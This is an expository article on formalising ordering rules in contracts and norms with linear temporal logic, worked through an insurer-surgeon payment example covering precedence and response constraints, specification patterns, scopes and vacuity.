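# Ordering constraints in linear temporal logic for norms, contracts and commitments

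## Runs, facts, commitments and the temporal operators

Many statutes, contracts and house rules specify the order in which things must happen. For example, under a contract, an insurer may be allowed to pay a surgeon only after the operation, and be required to pay eventually, with no set date, once the surgeon has sent the bill. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating such rules exactly, as conditions on the sequence of states in an interaction. Computer scientists developed it to check programs. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which independent programs or people interact, later used it for norms and promises.

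The surgeon example comes from *Commitments with Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and colleagues, 2011), in which an insurance company commits to paying a surgeon in its network only after a covered patient has undergone the procedure. In another example from the paper, a patient must get the company's approval before the procedure. Together, the two examples supply four steps: approval, operation, bill and payment.

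### The social state

*Constitutive and Regulative Specifications of Commitment Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2011) describes an interaction by its social state, the set of facts and commitments that hold between the agents at one moment. A fact is any proposition in the social state, such as "operated" or "paid", that is not a commitment. A commitment, written C(x, y, r, p), means that agent x (the debtor) owes agent y (the creditor) that p comes about if r holds. The insurer's promise is therefore C(insurer, surgeon, billed, paid). A commitment with no condition is written C(x, y, p). The social state is public, so anyone who watches what the agents do can work out which commitments hold without guessing at intentions.

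Commitments change as the facts change. Under the rules in *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (2024), a conditional commitment disappears when the creditor brings about its condition, and an unconditional one takes its place. That one ends when the debtor brings about what it promised. A run (or trace) is the sequence of social states that results. For the insurer and the surgeon, an orderly run looks like this:

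| State | Facts that hold | Commitment in force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | C(insurer, surgeon, billed, paid) |
| 1 | approved | C(insurer, surgeon, billed, paid) |
| 2 | approved, operated | C(insurer, surgeon, billed, paid) |
| 3 | approved, operated, billed | C(insurer, surgeon, paid) |
| 4 | approved, operated, billed, paid | none |

In the original form of LTL, a run never ends, so state 4 repeats for ever. Many applications instead use runs that stop, and *Tempus fugit* (2026) defines this version.

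A commitment alone does not fix the order of events, so requiring one event to happen only after another takes a different kind of rule. If the insurer pays at state 1, before anyone has operated, it has done what it promised and its commitment ends. Nothing in the commitment marks the payment as premature. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a worker who has committed to solve a task if someone assigns it. If the worker solves the task before anyone assigns it, the commitment still counts as met.

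### Constitutive and regulative rules

Baldoni and colleagues take the distinction between constitutive and regulative rules from the philosopher John Searle. Constitutive rules define what an action counts as. For example, sending an invoice counts as making "billed" true, and signing the network agreement counts as creating the insurer's commitment. Regulative rules specify how agents ought to carry out actions that already have a meaning, for instance that no payment should precede the operation.

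Their running example is the Contract Net Protocol, a standard procedure by which one agent hands out tasks to others. A constitutive rule makes sending a proposal count as a commitment to solve the task. A regulative rule adds that a proposal must come after a call for proposals. Another group could keep the same actions but drop the regulative rule to allow unsolicited proposals. Baldoni and colleagues concede that the line between the two kinds of rule is not easy to draw in general, and that it depends on the problem and the level of abstraction.

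A designer could instead build the order into the action by making "operated" a precondition of paying. An early payment would then be impossible rather than a breach. Baldoni and colleagues object that a rule nobody can break no longer regulates anything, and that a rule hidden inside an action's definition is hard to find and change. For software that controls every payment channel, impossibility may be what the designer wants, and they leave that choice open. But a real insurer can pay early by mistake. If the rule is separate from the action, the early payment changes the social state as any payment would, and the run counts as a violation. Baldoni and colleagues write such rules in their own language, 2CL, whose operators translate into LTL.

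### The operators

An LTL formula starts from atomic propositions, each of which is true or false in each state. Here these are the facts and the commitments. The logic does not look inside C(insurer, surgeon, paid); the commitment either holds in a state or it does not. Formulas combine through ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and through the temporal operators. Truth always belongs to a formula at a particular state of a run. The conditions below follow Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, with a and b standing for any formulas:

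- X a ("next") is true at state i if a is true at state i + 1.
- F a ("now or at some later state") is true at state i if a is true at some state j ≥ i.
- G a ("always from now on") is true at state i if a is true at every state j ≥ i.
- a U b ("strong until") is true at state i if b is true at some state j ≥ i, and a is true at every state from i up to but not including j.
- a W b ("weak until") is true at state i if a U b is true there, or if G a is.
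- O a ("once") is true at state i if a is true at some state j ≤ i.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at state 0.

Some of these operators can be defined from others. F a is shorthand for "true U a", and G a for ¬F ¬a, so X and U are enough to express all the future operators. O refers to the past, and standard LTL has no such operator. Adding past operators does not make it possible to express new conditions on a run as a whole, since any formula that uses them can be translated into one that doesn't. However, it can make formulas exponentially shorter, which Lidell and Piterman cite as a reason to include them.

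The next table evaluates the operators on the insurer's run. It adds one fact, "disputed", which is never true because nobody contests the bill.

| Formula | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X billed | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| F paid | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G operated | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬paid U operated | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
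| billed U disputed | no | no | no | no | no |
| billed W disputed | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| O approved | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬operated ∧ X operated | no | yes | no | no | no |

F paid is true at state 0 even though payment does not happen until state 4. The truth of a forward-looking formula depends on the whole run, including states not yet observed at state 0.

The formula ¬paid U operated is true at state 0 because "operated" becomes true at state 2 and "paid" is false at states 0 and 1. The formula is also true at state 4, even though "paid" holds there, because "operated" is already true and so "paid" does not have to be false at any state. This does not affect the rule, which depends only on the formula's value at state 0.

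U and W differ only on runs where the awaited condition never holds. For example, "billed W disputed" means that the bill stands until someone disputes it. If nobody ever does and the bill stands forever, the W formula is true throughout the run, but "billed U disputed" is false at every point because U requires an actual dispute.

Authors differ on whether the future includes the present, and the choice can change what a formula means. Computer scientists usually include it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) explains that philosophers usually prefer a strict reading, on which F and G concern only later moments. On the strict reading, G operated would already be true at state 1. On the inclusive reading, an insurer that pays in the same state in which the bill arrives has met the demand to pay eventually.

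The other is the letter U, whose meaning varies between papers. *Events in Property Patterns*, by Chechik and Păun, uses U for the strong until and W for the weak one, as above. Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* uses U for the weak until and a separate symbol for the strong. Baldoni and colleagues also describe their U as weak. Manna and Pnueli, in *Proving Precedence Properties*, call the weak version "unless". Anyone copying a formula from one paper into another has to check which until it contains, because a rule that only forbids early payment can turn into one that also requires the operation to take place.

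### Lasting states and momentary events

In the insurer's run, every fact stays true once it becomes true. A proposition can also mark a momentary event, as when "operate" is true only in state 2 and "pay" only in state 4. The English wording of a rule often leaves unclear whether a phrase describes a lasting fact or a momentary event. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translating English into a related logic for measured signals, treats phrases like "drops below" as events only where the requirement specifies a change, and otherwise as conditions on a state.

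The choice between lasting facts and events determines which formula expresses the rule. With lasting facts, G(paid → operated) is enough to exclude every run in which payment comes before the operation. With events, the corresponding formula G(pay → operate) allows payment only at the moment of surgery, so the orderly run violates it at state 4. The rule for events is instead G(pay → O operate), which means that whenever a payment occurs, an operation occurs then or occurred earlier. O adds nothing to lasting facts, so the table's row for O approved matches the states in which "approved" holds.

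Repetition causes more trouble. Suppose the surgeon treats a second patient and bills again. "Billed" and "paid" are both already true, so the first payment satisfies "once billed, eventually paid" permanently, and the second bill can go unpaid without a breach. If the propositions represent events instead, each new bill requires a payment at or after it, but a single late payment would still satisfy the requirement for two bills. The practical remedy is to give each claim its own propositions. Marengo and colleagues, whose runs are sequences of events rather than states, assume that no event repeats and distinguish instances by transaction numbers or timestamps.

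LTL can also recover the event from the lasting fact. The formula ¬p ∧ X p is true exactly where p is false now and true in the next state. For "operated" that is state 1 and no other, as the last row of the table shows. Păun and Chechik, in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, call this an up edge, and p ∧ X ¬p a down edge, and they warn that an edge shows one state before the change has taken effect. Their example is a robot that, after putting an object on a belt, must hold no other object until a sensor fires. The obvious formula is

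G((hold ∧ X ¬hold) → (¬hold U sensor)).

The formula is wrong because it requires ¬hold one state too early. The robot still holds the object in the state where the down edge is true, so the formula rules out correct behaviour. Putting X in front of the part after the arrow fixes this.

Such slips are easy to make. When Chechik and Păun adapted a standard formula for "P is absent between Q and R" so that Q and R were changes instead of states, their first attempt needed three corrections. A past operator for "in the previous state" avoids many of these slips because it detects a change just after it happens, but SPIN, the checking tool they used, did not have one.

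X brings a further difficulty because it refers to the next state, and the number of states in a run can depend on how often somebody records them. In the insurer's run, X approved is true at state 0. If the insurer's log lists state 0 twice, the formula becomes false at the start, although nothing else has changed. Repeating states never affects a formula without X. Nor does it affect F(¬approved ∧ X approved), which only requires the change to happen at some point. Păun and Chechik prove more generally that if repeating states cannot affect A or B, it cannot affect F(¬A ∧ X A ∧ X B) either. Deciding whether repetition can affect an arbitrary formula is computationally hard (PSPACE-complete), so it is useful to have patterns already proved safe. A contract seldom refers to "the next entry of the log", so a bare X in a formalised clause is suspect.

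### From programs to agents

Arthur Prior founded modern temporal logic in the 1950s to clarify philosophical problems about the open future and human freedom. Pnueli brought it to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). He had in mind programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final result to judge them by. Such a system can instead be required to grant every request eventually, which Pnueli wrote as G(p → F q). The insurer's duty to pay once billed has the same form. Pnueli's logic had only F and G. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi added "until" in *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980), after finding that they needed it to analyze fairness between competing requests.

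A formula is more attractive than a script for agents because it leaves them more choice about the order of events. Suppose that approval, operation, bill and payment each happen once, one at a time. These events can occur in 24 orders, and a script that lists the steps permits only one. The rule that payment comes only after the operation permits 12, including orders in which the insurer approves an emergency operation afterwards or the surgeon sends the bill in advance. If the insurer also requires approval before the operation, four orders remain, since the bill may still come at any point.

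Rules over facts also leave open which action brings a fact about. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio, 2011) gives the example of a shop with the rule "paid before sent", where only paying cash counts as making "paid" true. When the shop starts to accept credit cards, it adds a second action with the same effect, and the rule still applies unchanged. A rule about the action of paying cash would exclude customers paying by card until someone rewrote it.

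The agents have more to work out in return. A script specifies the insurer's next action, whereas a set of formulas specifies only which runs are acceptable, so the insurer must plan one itself. It may also decide that breaking the rule is worth the sanction.

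## "Only after": precedence constraints

A precedence constraint is a rule of the form "B only after A". In the insurance example, A is the operation and B is the payment. The rule forbids B in every state before the first one in which A holds, and from then on it forbids nothing. If A never holds, B may never hold either. The weak until expresses exactly this:

¬B W A

The insurer's rule is ¬paid W operated, which has the general form ¬B W A. By the definition of W, this is short for (¬B U A) ∨ G ¬B. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, part of Specification Patterns, an online catalogue of common specifications, lists an equivalent of W that needs only the strong until, U. With it, ¬B W A becomes F B → (¬B U A), or "if B ever holds, it is false until A holds".

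### Why the until has to be weak

Suppose a patient takes out a policy and never needs surgery. Nobody operates and nobody pays, so "operated" and "paid" are false in every state, and the insurer has kept to the rule. The formula ¬paid W operated is true at state 0 because G ¬paid is true there. But ¬paid U operated is false because the strong until requires a state in which "operated" holds. Formalizing the rule with the strong until would therefore put the insurer in breach of its payment terms if the patient never had surgery.

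U and W differ only when the awaited condition never holds. Both formulas reject runs where B holds but A never does, so they disagree only on runs like this one, where neither A nor B ever holds.

¬B U A is equivalent to (¬B W A) ∧ F A, so the strong until adds the demand that A happen. A contract may contain that demand, for instance if the surgeon has promised to operate. Even then, it is better to write F operated as a separate formula, so that the lack of an operation violates the surgeon's promise and not the insurer's payment rule.

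### The same rule in the past tense

The rule can also be written as a condition on the past, G(B → O A), of which G(pay → O operate) is an instance for events. On every run, ¬B W A and G(B → O A) have the same truth value at state 0.

Suppose ¬B W A is true at state 0, and take any state n in which B holds. Then G ¬B is false at state 0, so ¬B U A must be true there. So A holds in some state j, and B is false in every state before j. Since B holds in state n, j is at or before n, so O A is true at n. This is true for every state n in which B holds, so G(B → O A) is true at state 0.

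Now suppose G(B → O A) is true at state 0. If A never holds, O A is false everywhere, so B is false everywhere and G ¬B is true. If A holds somewhere, let j be the first such state. O A is false in every state before j, so B is too, and ¬B U A is true. In both cases ¬B W A is true at state 0.

Markey (2004), in *Past is for Free*, uses the example that a system may grant something only if there has been a request. Besides the past-tense formula, he gives a version with no past operator:

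¬(¬request U (grant ∧ ¬request))

No run may reach a grant without a request on the way. In *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns*, Bryndin (2010) uses the same form as an intermediate step in proving that ¬B W A fits his definition of precedence. By that definition, whenever B holds in a state, A holds in that state or an earlier one.

The equivalence holds only at the start of a run. Suppose "operate" and "pay" are momentary events that occur in states 2 and 4 respectively. At state 3, G(pay → O operate) is true because the operation has already happened, but ¬pay W operate is false because no further operation precedes the payment. Markey calls formulas initially equivalent if they agree at state 0, and globally equivalent if they agree in every state.

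Initially equivalent formulas can differ in meaning once they are part of a larger formula. Adding another G in front of G(B → O A) changes nothing, but adding G in front of ¬B W A makes the rule start afresh in every state, including those where B holds. In those states, ¬B W A is true only if A also holds, so G(¬B W A) is equivalent to G(B → A), which is too strict for events.

Otherwise the choice between the two forms is mostly a matter of convenience. Markey notes that model checking, the automatic test of whether a system satisfies a formula, is PSPACE-complete for LTL with or without past operators. However, SPIN and some other checkers did not yet support past operators when he was writing, so their users needed the until form.

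### What precedence does not require

A precedence constraint never requires B to occur. If the surgeon operates in state 1 and nothing else ever happens, ¬paid W operated is true, although the surgeon has received no money. The insurer's duty to pay comes from its commitment, C(insurer, surgeon, billed, paid). Requiring payment to follow the operation at some point would be a response constraint. *Precedence Property Pattern*, the catalogue's entry, describes precedence and response as something like converses. Precedence requires every effect to have an earlier cause but allows causes without effects, while response requires every cause to have a later effect but allows effects without causes.

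English blurs this difference. "The insurer pays only after the operation" is a precedence constraint, but "the insurer pays after the operation" may well mean that the insurer must wait and must then pay. Formalising that reading requires both constraints.

A also does not make B permissible, because other rules may still prohibit B. The catalogue's other name for precedence, "Enables", could therefore mislead a reader who has contracts in mind. The operation lifts only one prohibition on payment. If the contract also requires approval before payment, an insurer that pays for an unapproved operation satisfies ¬paid W operated but violates ¬paid W approved.

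The formula also doesn't include an agent. It excludes runs in which payment comes too early, but doesn't specify whether the insurer, its bank or its software is at fault.

### Readings of "only after"

*PROPEL*, by Smith, Avrunin and colleagues, describes a tool for identifying the choices that a plain English requirement leaves unstated. They began it after finding that the catalogue's patterns missed subtle differences in meaning when applied to actual requirements. For the sentence "After the elevator button is pushed, the elevator closes its doors", they list six separate options, which combine into 64 versions of the rule. Their template for precedence leaves open, among other things, whether other events may come between A and B and whether B may recur after a single A.

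Two more past operators help to state the possible meanings of the clause "the insurer shall pay only after approval", whose events are "approve" and "pay". Y a ("in the previous state") is true at state i if i > 0 and a is true at state i − 1. The formula a S b ("since") is true at state i if b is true at some state j ≤ i and a is true at every state after j, up to and including i. Each run in the table satisfies the basic constraint, ¬pay W approve, but violates the stricter reading beside it. Commas separate states, and no events occur after the last one.

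| Reading | Formula | Run that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval comes strictly before payment | ¬pay W (approve ∧ ¬pay) | approve and pay in one state |
| Each payment needs a fresh approval | (¬pay W approve) ∧ G(pay → X(¬pay W approve)) | approve, pay, pay |
| Approval comes immediately before payment | G(pay → Y approve) | approve, bill, pay |
| Approval is still in force at payment | G(pay → (¬withdraw S approve)) | approve, withdraw, pay |

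The simple run "approve, pay" satisfies all four.

The basic constraint allows A and B to occur in the same state, and the strict one does not. The difference matters for an insurer whose software might approve and pay a small claim in one transaction, which its log shows as a single state. Published formulas differ on this, even within the catalogue. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, the paper by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett that presents the catalogue, gives the strict form, F B → (¬B U (A ∧ ¬B)), with a note that A must strictly precede B. But its formula for precedence before a given event allows A and B together, and so does the ¬B W A on Specification Patterns.

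Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995) write "no problem will ever occur without a cause" as ¬(¬cause U problem). This formula is also strict. It omits the "∧ ¬request" in Markey's version, so it is false when the first cause coincides with the problem. If events always happen one at a time, the strict and non-strict versions are equivalent.

Under the basic constraint, a single approval covers any number of payments, as *Precedence Property Pattern* notes. The stricter formula restarts the rule in the state after each payment, so approvals do not accumulate. The sequence "approve, approve, pay, pay" therefore breaks it, even though there are as many approvals as payments. No LTL formula can express the rule that payments never outnumber approvals, because that would require counting with no upper limit. If every claim has its own propositions and the insurer pays each claim only once, the basic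 constraint is enough.

Sometimes an earlier A should stop counting once some other event occurs. *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) considers an alarm that may ring only if there has been a problem. After somebody resets the alarm, problems from before the reset should no longer justify it. The paper expresses this as G(reset → N G(alarm → O problem)), where the added operator N ("from now on") discards everything before the current state. Without N, a problem from before the reset would still justify the alarm, because O covers the whole past. Model checking with N is in general EXPSPACE-complete, a harder class than PSPACE.

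This rule can be written without N as G(reset → (¬alarm W problem)), because the until form does not refer to the past. An insurer whose approvals lapse at the start of each policy year could likewise use G(newyear → (¬pay W approve)).

**Immediately before.** *TD 4 : formules du passé en LTL* (2008), an exercise sheet from a French verification course at MPRI, asks students to formalise, with and without past operators, the rule that whenever an alarm rings, there was a crash at the previous instant. With past operators, the rule is G(alarm → Y crash). Without them, it can be written ¬alarm ∧ G(X alarm → crash), where ¬alarm is needed to rule out an alarm in state 0, which has no previous state.

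Like a bare X, both versions can fail just because the log repeats a state. A contract that says "immediately before" more likely means that some particular thing, such as a change to the claim, must not come in between. G(pay → (¬amend S approve)) expresses that, and repeated log entries do not affect it.

**Still in force.** The basic constraint ignores withdrawal completely, since an approval that once existed satisfies it for ever. The formula in the table requires that nobody has withdrawn the approval since the last time somebody gave it. A tool without past operators can use

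(¬pay W approve) ∧ G(withdraw → (¬pay W approve)),

which forbids payment at the start and after each withdrawal until a new approval arrives.

If "approved" is a fact that becomes false when approval is withdrawn, the formula is G(pay → approved). Here "pay" must be an event. With the lasting fact "paid", G(paid → approved) would require the approval to stay in force forever after the payment, so an insurer that paid properly would be in breach if anyone later withdrew the approval.

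### The pattern catalogue

Dwyer and colleagues compiled their catalogue because correct formulas are hard to write, even for simple requirements. In their opening example, an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. Expressing this in LTL takes several nested until operators. They supposed that most specifications people need fall into a few types, so users could copy a tested formula and fill in their own propositions.

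To check this, they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources. They took examples from published papers and from student projects in two offerings of Dwyer's graduate course, asked researchers who had built or used verification tools, and posted requests to mailing lists and newsgroups. They compared each specification with the patterns by hand. About ten specifications contained clear errors, and they counted these as matches if the intended rule was obvious and fitted a pattern.

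In all, 511 specifications (92%) matched a pattern. Response was the most common, with 245, followed by universality (something always holds) with 119 and absence (something never holds) with 85. Precedence had 26, as did existence (something holds at least once).

Dwyer and colleagues also have a pattern for precedence with more than two steps, the precedence chain, but found only one example of it. A chain can allow runs that a series of ordinary precedence constraints excludes. The chain "approval and then an operation must precede payment" allows the run "operate, approve, operate, pay", because an approval followed by an operation comes before the payment. The pair ¬operate W approve and ¬pay W operate excludes that run, because the first operation comes before any approval.

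The researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the 555 specifications, so the sample was not independent of the people who studied it. They wrote 139 of these after the pattern system existed, and all 139 fitted it. Without those 139, 372 of the remaining 416 specifications (89%) still fit, so familiarity with the patterns explains little of the result.

The counts may not carry over to contracts, because the specifications came from areas such as communication protocols, avionics, operating systems and databases, and Dwyer and colleagues list no legal texts among them. Contracts contain many approvals and notices that must come before other acts, so precedence may well account for more than one in twenty of their requirements. Dwyer and colleagues also did not test whether the patterns help people write correct formulas. They believed that the patterns do, but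 acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal and that a proper answer would need experiments with human subjects.

### Precedence within a scope

Many rules apply only during part of a run. The catalogue calls that part the scope of the rule and provides five kinds. A scope includes the state that opens it but not the state that closes it. With Q for the opening and R for the closing, Specification Patterns gives these formulas for "B only after A":

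| Scope | Formula |
|---|---|
| Globally | ¬B W A |
| Before R | F R → (¬B U (A ∨ R)) |
| After Q | G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ (¬B W A)) |
| Between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬B U (A ∨ R))) |
| After Q until R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬B W (A ∨ R))) |

Suppose the insurer's rule is that between a patient's admission to hospital and discharge, it pays only after an operation. With all four as events, the "between" formula becomes

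G((admit ∧ ¬discharge ∧ F discharge) → (¬pay U (operate ∨ discharge))).

The part before the arrow is true at each admission that is followed by a discharge. From that state on, the part after the arrow forbids payment until the patient has an operation or is discharged. The strong until adds no further requirement here, because F discharge already guarantees that the wait will end.

The run "admit, operate, pay, discharge" satisfies the formula. So does "admit, discharge, pay", since the payment falls outside the hospital stay. The run "operate, admit, pay, discharge" violates it because the until is evaluated from the admission onward, so an operation before the stay does not count.

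If the patient is never discharged, the run "admit, pay" also satisfies the formula, because a "between" scope requires a closing event. The same run violates the "after Q until R" version, which does not require one. An insurer would probably want this second version, because the payment is early whether or not the patient is discharged.

A repeated opening event causes more trouble. In the run "admit, operate, admit, pay, discharge", the hospital records a second admission when the patient moves between wards. The catalogue's formula applies separately from each admission, so the run violates it because no operation occurs between the second admission and the payment. Smith and colleagues ignore a second opening event while the scope is still open, so on their reading the run is acceptable.

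The difference becomes severe if a lasting fact such as "in hospital" replaces the event "admit". The catalogue's formula then restarts in every state of the stay, so payment is acceptable only in the same state as an operation. An extra G had the same effect on ¬B W A.

The "after Q" formula has a separate fault. Bryndin takes this scope to begin at the first Q, as the catalogue's diagram suggests. Suppose that after a fraud alert, an insurer may pay only after a review, and the run is "alert, pay, alert, review". The insurer has broken the rule by paying after the first alert without a review. But the formula on Specification Patterns accepts the run, because it requires only that there be some alert after which no payment is made before a review, and the second alert meets that condition.

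Bryndin's list of the catalogue's formulas has a different one for this scope, ¬Q W (Q ∧ (¬B W A)). It applies the rule from the first Q onward and correctly rejects the run. If every alert should require a new review before payment, the formula is G(alert → (¬pay W review)), which has the same form as the formula for the alarm and its reset.

These scoped versions have had little testing in practice. Of the 26 precedence specifications in the survey, 25 applied globally and one after a given event. Bryndin, who checked many of the catalogue's formulas by proof, covered only the global form of precedence. Anyone who copies a scoped formula should first try it on a few short runs, including one in which the opening event happens twice.

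## "Eventually must hold": response constraints

A response constraint requires B to follow A: whenever A holds, B must hold in the same state or a later one. In the insurance example, once the surgeon has sent a bill, the insurer must pay sooner or later. The formula is

G(A → F B)

The arrow limits the requirement F B to states in which A holds, and G applies the rule to every state of the run. Without G, bill → F pay would apply only to a bill that arrives in state 0.

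Two simpler formulas are easy to write by mistake. F pay requires a payment whether or not anyone sends a bill. F bill → F pay requires a payment only if there is a bill, but the payment may come before the bill. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists both G(A → F B) and F A → F B among the patterns of Declare, a language that describes business processes by constraints, and calls the second "responded existence". The table shows whether each of the three formulas holds at state 0, with "bill" and "pay" as momentary events. Commas separate states, and nothing happens after the last event.

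| Run | F pay | F bill → F pay | G(bill → F pay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no events | no | yes | yes |
| bill | no | no | no |
| bill, pay | yes | yes | yes |
| pay, bill | yes | yes | no |
| bill, pay, bill | yes | yes | no |
| bill, bill, pay | yes | yes | yes |

Only the response constraint rejects the fourth and fifth runs, where the last bill goes unpaid.

This advantage disappears with lasting facts, because a single payment then makes F paid true in every state of the run. The formulas G(billed → F paid) and F billed → F paid therefore fail on the same runs, those in which "billed" holds at some point and "paid" never does.

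### When A never happens

A run without any bills satisfies G(bill → F pay), because the part before the arrow is never true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. For a contract it is usually the right result, since an insurer that receives no bills owes nothing. But it can hide a mistake when someone checks a whole system. Suppose a fault in the insurer's software discards every incoming bill before recording it. No run ever contains "bill", so every run satisfies the constraint and the system passes the check, even though the insurer never pays anyone.

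The usual way to test whether G(bill → F pay) holds vacuously is to replace part of the formula and check again. Replacing F pay with "false" gives G(bill → false), which is equivalent to G ¬bill. If the system still passes, it never records a bill, so the first result was no evidence that it pays. Finding a run that satisfies F bill would confirm that the constraint applies to something.

Replacing "bill" with "true" gives G F pay, which requires payments to keep coming for ever. A system that satisfies this version pays whether or not bills arrive. The general definition also counts this as vacuity, because part of the formula made no difference, but the behaviour may well be intended, for example if an insurer has agreed to pay its surgeons a monthly retainer. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that users do not regard every vacuity as a problem, and that some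 definitions of vacuity require a lot of computation to check. They propose a narrower test, temporal antecedent failure, which looks for conditions that never arise, like the missing bill.

### One payment for several bills

In the last run of the table, one payment counts as the response to two bills. *Response Property Pattern*, in the pattern catalogue, notes that several causes may share one effect. This is acceptable when one visit from a waiter answers any number of calls from the same table, but not when a customer pays two coins and receives only one coin's worth of goods.

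*A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga and colleagues, 2025) divides the rule into six types using up to three questions. May a second request arrive while one is pending? If so, does one response settle all the pending requests? And may a response come when nothing is pending? Three short runs are enough to tell the six types apart. The table applies them to bills and payments and gives Aiba and colleagues' everyday example of each type.

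| Example | bill, bill, pay | bill, pay, pay | bill, bill, pay, pay | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a waiter | yes | yes | yes | G(bill → F pay) |
| Acknowledging a message | yes | no | no | G(bill → F pay) ∧ G(pay → Y(¬pay S bill)) |
| Relaying each message at least once | no | yes | yes | none |
| Vending machine | no | no | yes | none |
| Taking a numbered ticket | no | yes | no | G(bill → X(¬bill U pay)) |
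| Light switch | no | no | no | G(bill → X(¬bill U pay)) ∧ G(pay → Y(¬pay S bill)) |

The formula with S allows a payment only if there has been a bill since the last payment. Aiba and colleagues offer it as a candidate without a proof, but its correctness follows from the definition of "since" as long as a bill and a payment never occur in the same state. The formula with X requires a payment after each bill and forbids another bill before that payment, so it restricts the surgeon as well as the insurer. A surgeon who bills twice in a row violates it even if the insurer then pays twice.

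The relaying and vending types require an unbounded count of pending requests, which LTL cannot express. For relaying, Aiba and colleagues prove that the right condition is that every final stretch of the run contains at least as many responses as requests. Comparing totals for the whole run is not enough. The run "pay, pay, bill, bill, pay" has three payments and two bills, but it violates the condition because only one payment comes after the bills. They express both types in a variant of CaRet, a logic designed to match calls with returns in programs, but found no available tool for monitoring it.

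The right type of constraint can also depend on whose position the rule describes. In the ticket example, a client takes only one ticket at a time, but the desk issues tickets to many clients and has to call each one. An insurer with thousands of claims is in the same position as the desk.

A practical solution is to attach data to the events. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) extends the response pattern with a condition on the data of A and another that relates the data of B to it. If x is a claim number, the insurer's rule becomes

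G(∀x (bill(x) → F pay(x))).

Each claim now needs its own payment. If the surgeon sends a second bill with the same number before the insurer has paid, one payment covers both. If the repeat bill arrives after the payment, the insurer must pay again, so the contract should exclude such bills.

### When B already holds

Suppose a contract requires a patient who reports an accident to provide a medical certificate, and we write this as G(report → F certified). If the patient provided a certificate last year and "certified" is still true, the patient satisfies the rule at the moment of the report. Requiring X F certified instead, which starts from the next state, still lets the old certificate satisfy the rule, because "certified" is still true there.

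To require a new certificate, the formula has to refer to a change. Chechik and Păun give a version of response in which both A and B are changes from false to true:

G((¬A ∧ X A) → F(¬B ∧ X B))

They allow the two changes to happen at the same moment. However, the formula is unsuitable for a fact that never lapses. If "certified" stays true forever, it can't become true again, so a patient who sends a second certificate still violates the rule. In that case, sending a certificate should be a separate event.

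In other contracts, earlier performance should count. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, calls an obligation preemptive if someone can fulfil it before it comes into force. His example of the opposite kind is an Australian telecommunications code that requires suppliers to acknowledge complaints, since nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. For events, a preemptive obligation without a deadline is

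G(A → (O B ∨ F B)).

This formula requires B at some state of the run, earlier or later, wherever A holds. At state 0 it is therefore equivalent to F A → F B, so F A → F B, which ignores order, is the correct formula for a duty that a person may discharge in advance.

Governatori illustrates preemptive obligations with a clause in Australia's anti-money-laundering law that requires certain reports on the movement of cash to be given at any time before the cash is moved. The formula F move → F report would be too lenient, because a report made afterwards would also satisfy it. The clause is a precedence constraint, ¬move W report.

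A different strengthening requires A to last until B arrives:

G(A → (A U B))

For example, G(open → (open U resolved)) requires an open complaint to stay open until somebody resolves it, so a supplier cannot close the file before then. The until is strong, so the complaint must eventually be resolved. This form suits only lasting conditions. If A were the event "bill", the surgeon would have to send a bill in every state until the insurer paid. The form G(A → (¬Z U B)) instead keeps another event, Z, out of the interval. For instance, G(bill → (¬cancel U pay)) forbids an insurer from cancelling a policy between bill and payment.

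### Achieving and maintaining

All the duties so far require somebody to bring something about at least once. Governatori calls these achievement obligations, and calls duties that require a condition to hold throughout a period maintenance obligations. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), he argues that LTL may be unsuitable for norms. As part of that argument, he considers F for achievement and G for maintenance, with U replacing G when the duty covers only an interval. With a trigger A, the formulas are as follows.

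| Obligation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Achieve B at some point | G(A → F B) |
| Achieve B no later than event D | G(A → (¬D U B)) |
| Maintain B for ever | G(A → G B) |
| Maintain B until event D | G(A → (B W D)) |

The telecommunications code contains both kinds. Acknowledging a complaint is an achievement. While a complaint about a disputed amount remains unresolved, the supplier must also refrain from credit management action over that amount, which is a duty to maintain a state of inaction:

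G(complain → (¬collect W resolve))

The weak until is the right choice because the supplier must hold off even if nobody ever resolves the complaint. This example suggests that a prohibition that ends with some event has the same form as a precedence constraint that restarts after each trigger. The code also requires suppliers to "immediately" acknowledge a complaint made in person or by telephone. Governatori classifies this as a punctual obligation, which is in force at only one point. If the complaint and the acknowledgement belong to the same state, its formula is G(complain → acknowledge).

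The choice between F and G changes what counts as a failure. A single state without B violates a maintenance obligation (G), while an achievement obligation (F) fails only if B is absent from the whole period. "The surgeon shall hold liability insurance" is a maintenance obligation. If someone writes it as F insured, one day of cover satisfies it permanently.

### "Eventually" without a limit

Suppose the insurer receives a bill and postpones payment by a day, every day, forever. This run violates G(bill → F pay), but the insurer has not broken the rule on any particular day, because paying the next day would still satisfy it. In general, no finite part of a run can refute a response constraint. The insurer can therefore answer every demand by saying that it will pay later, which is consistent with the formula.

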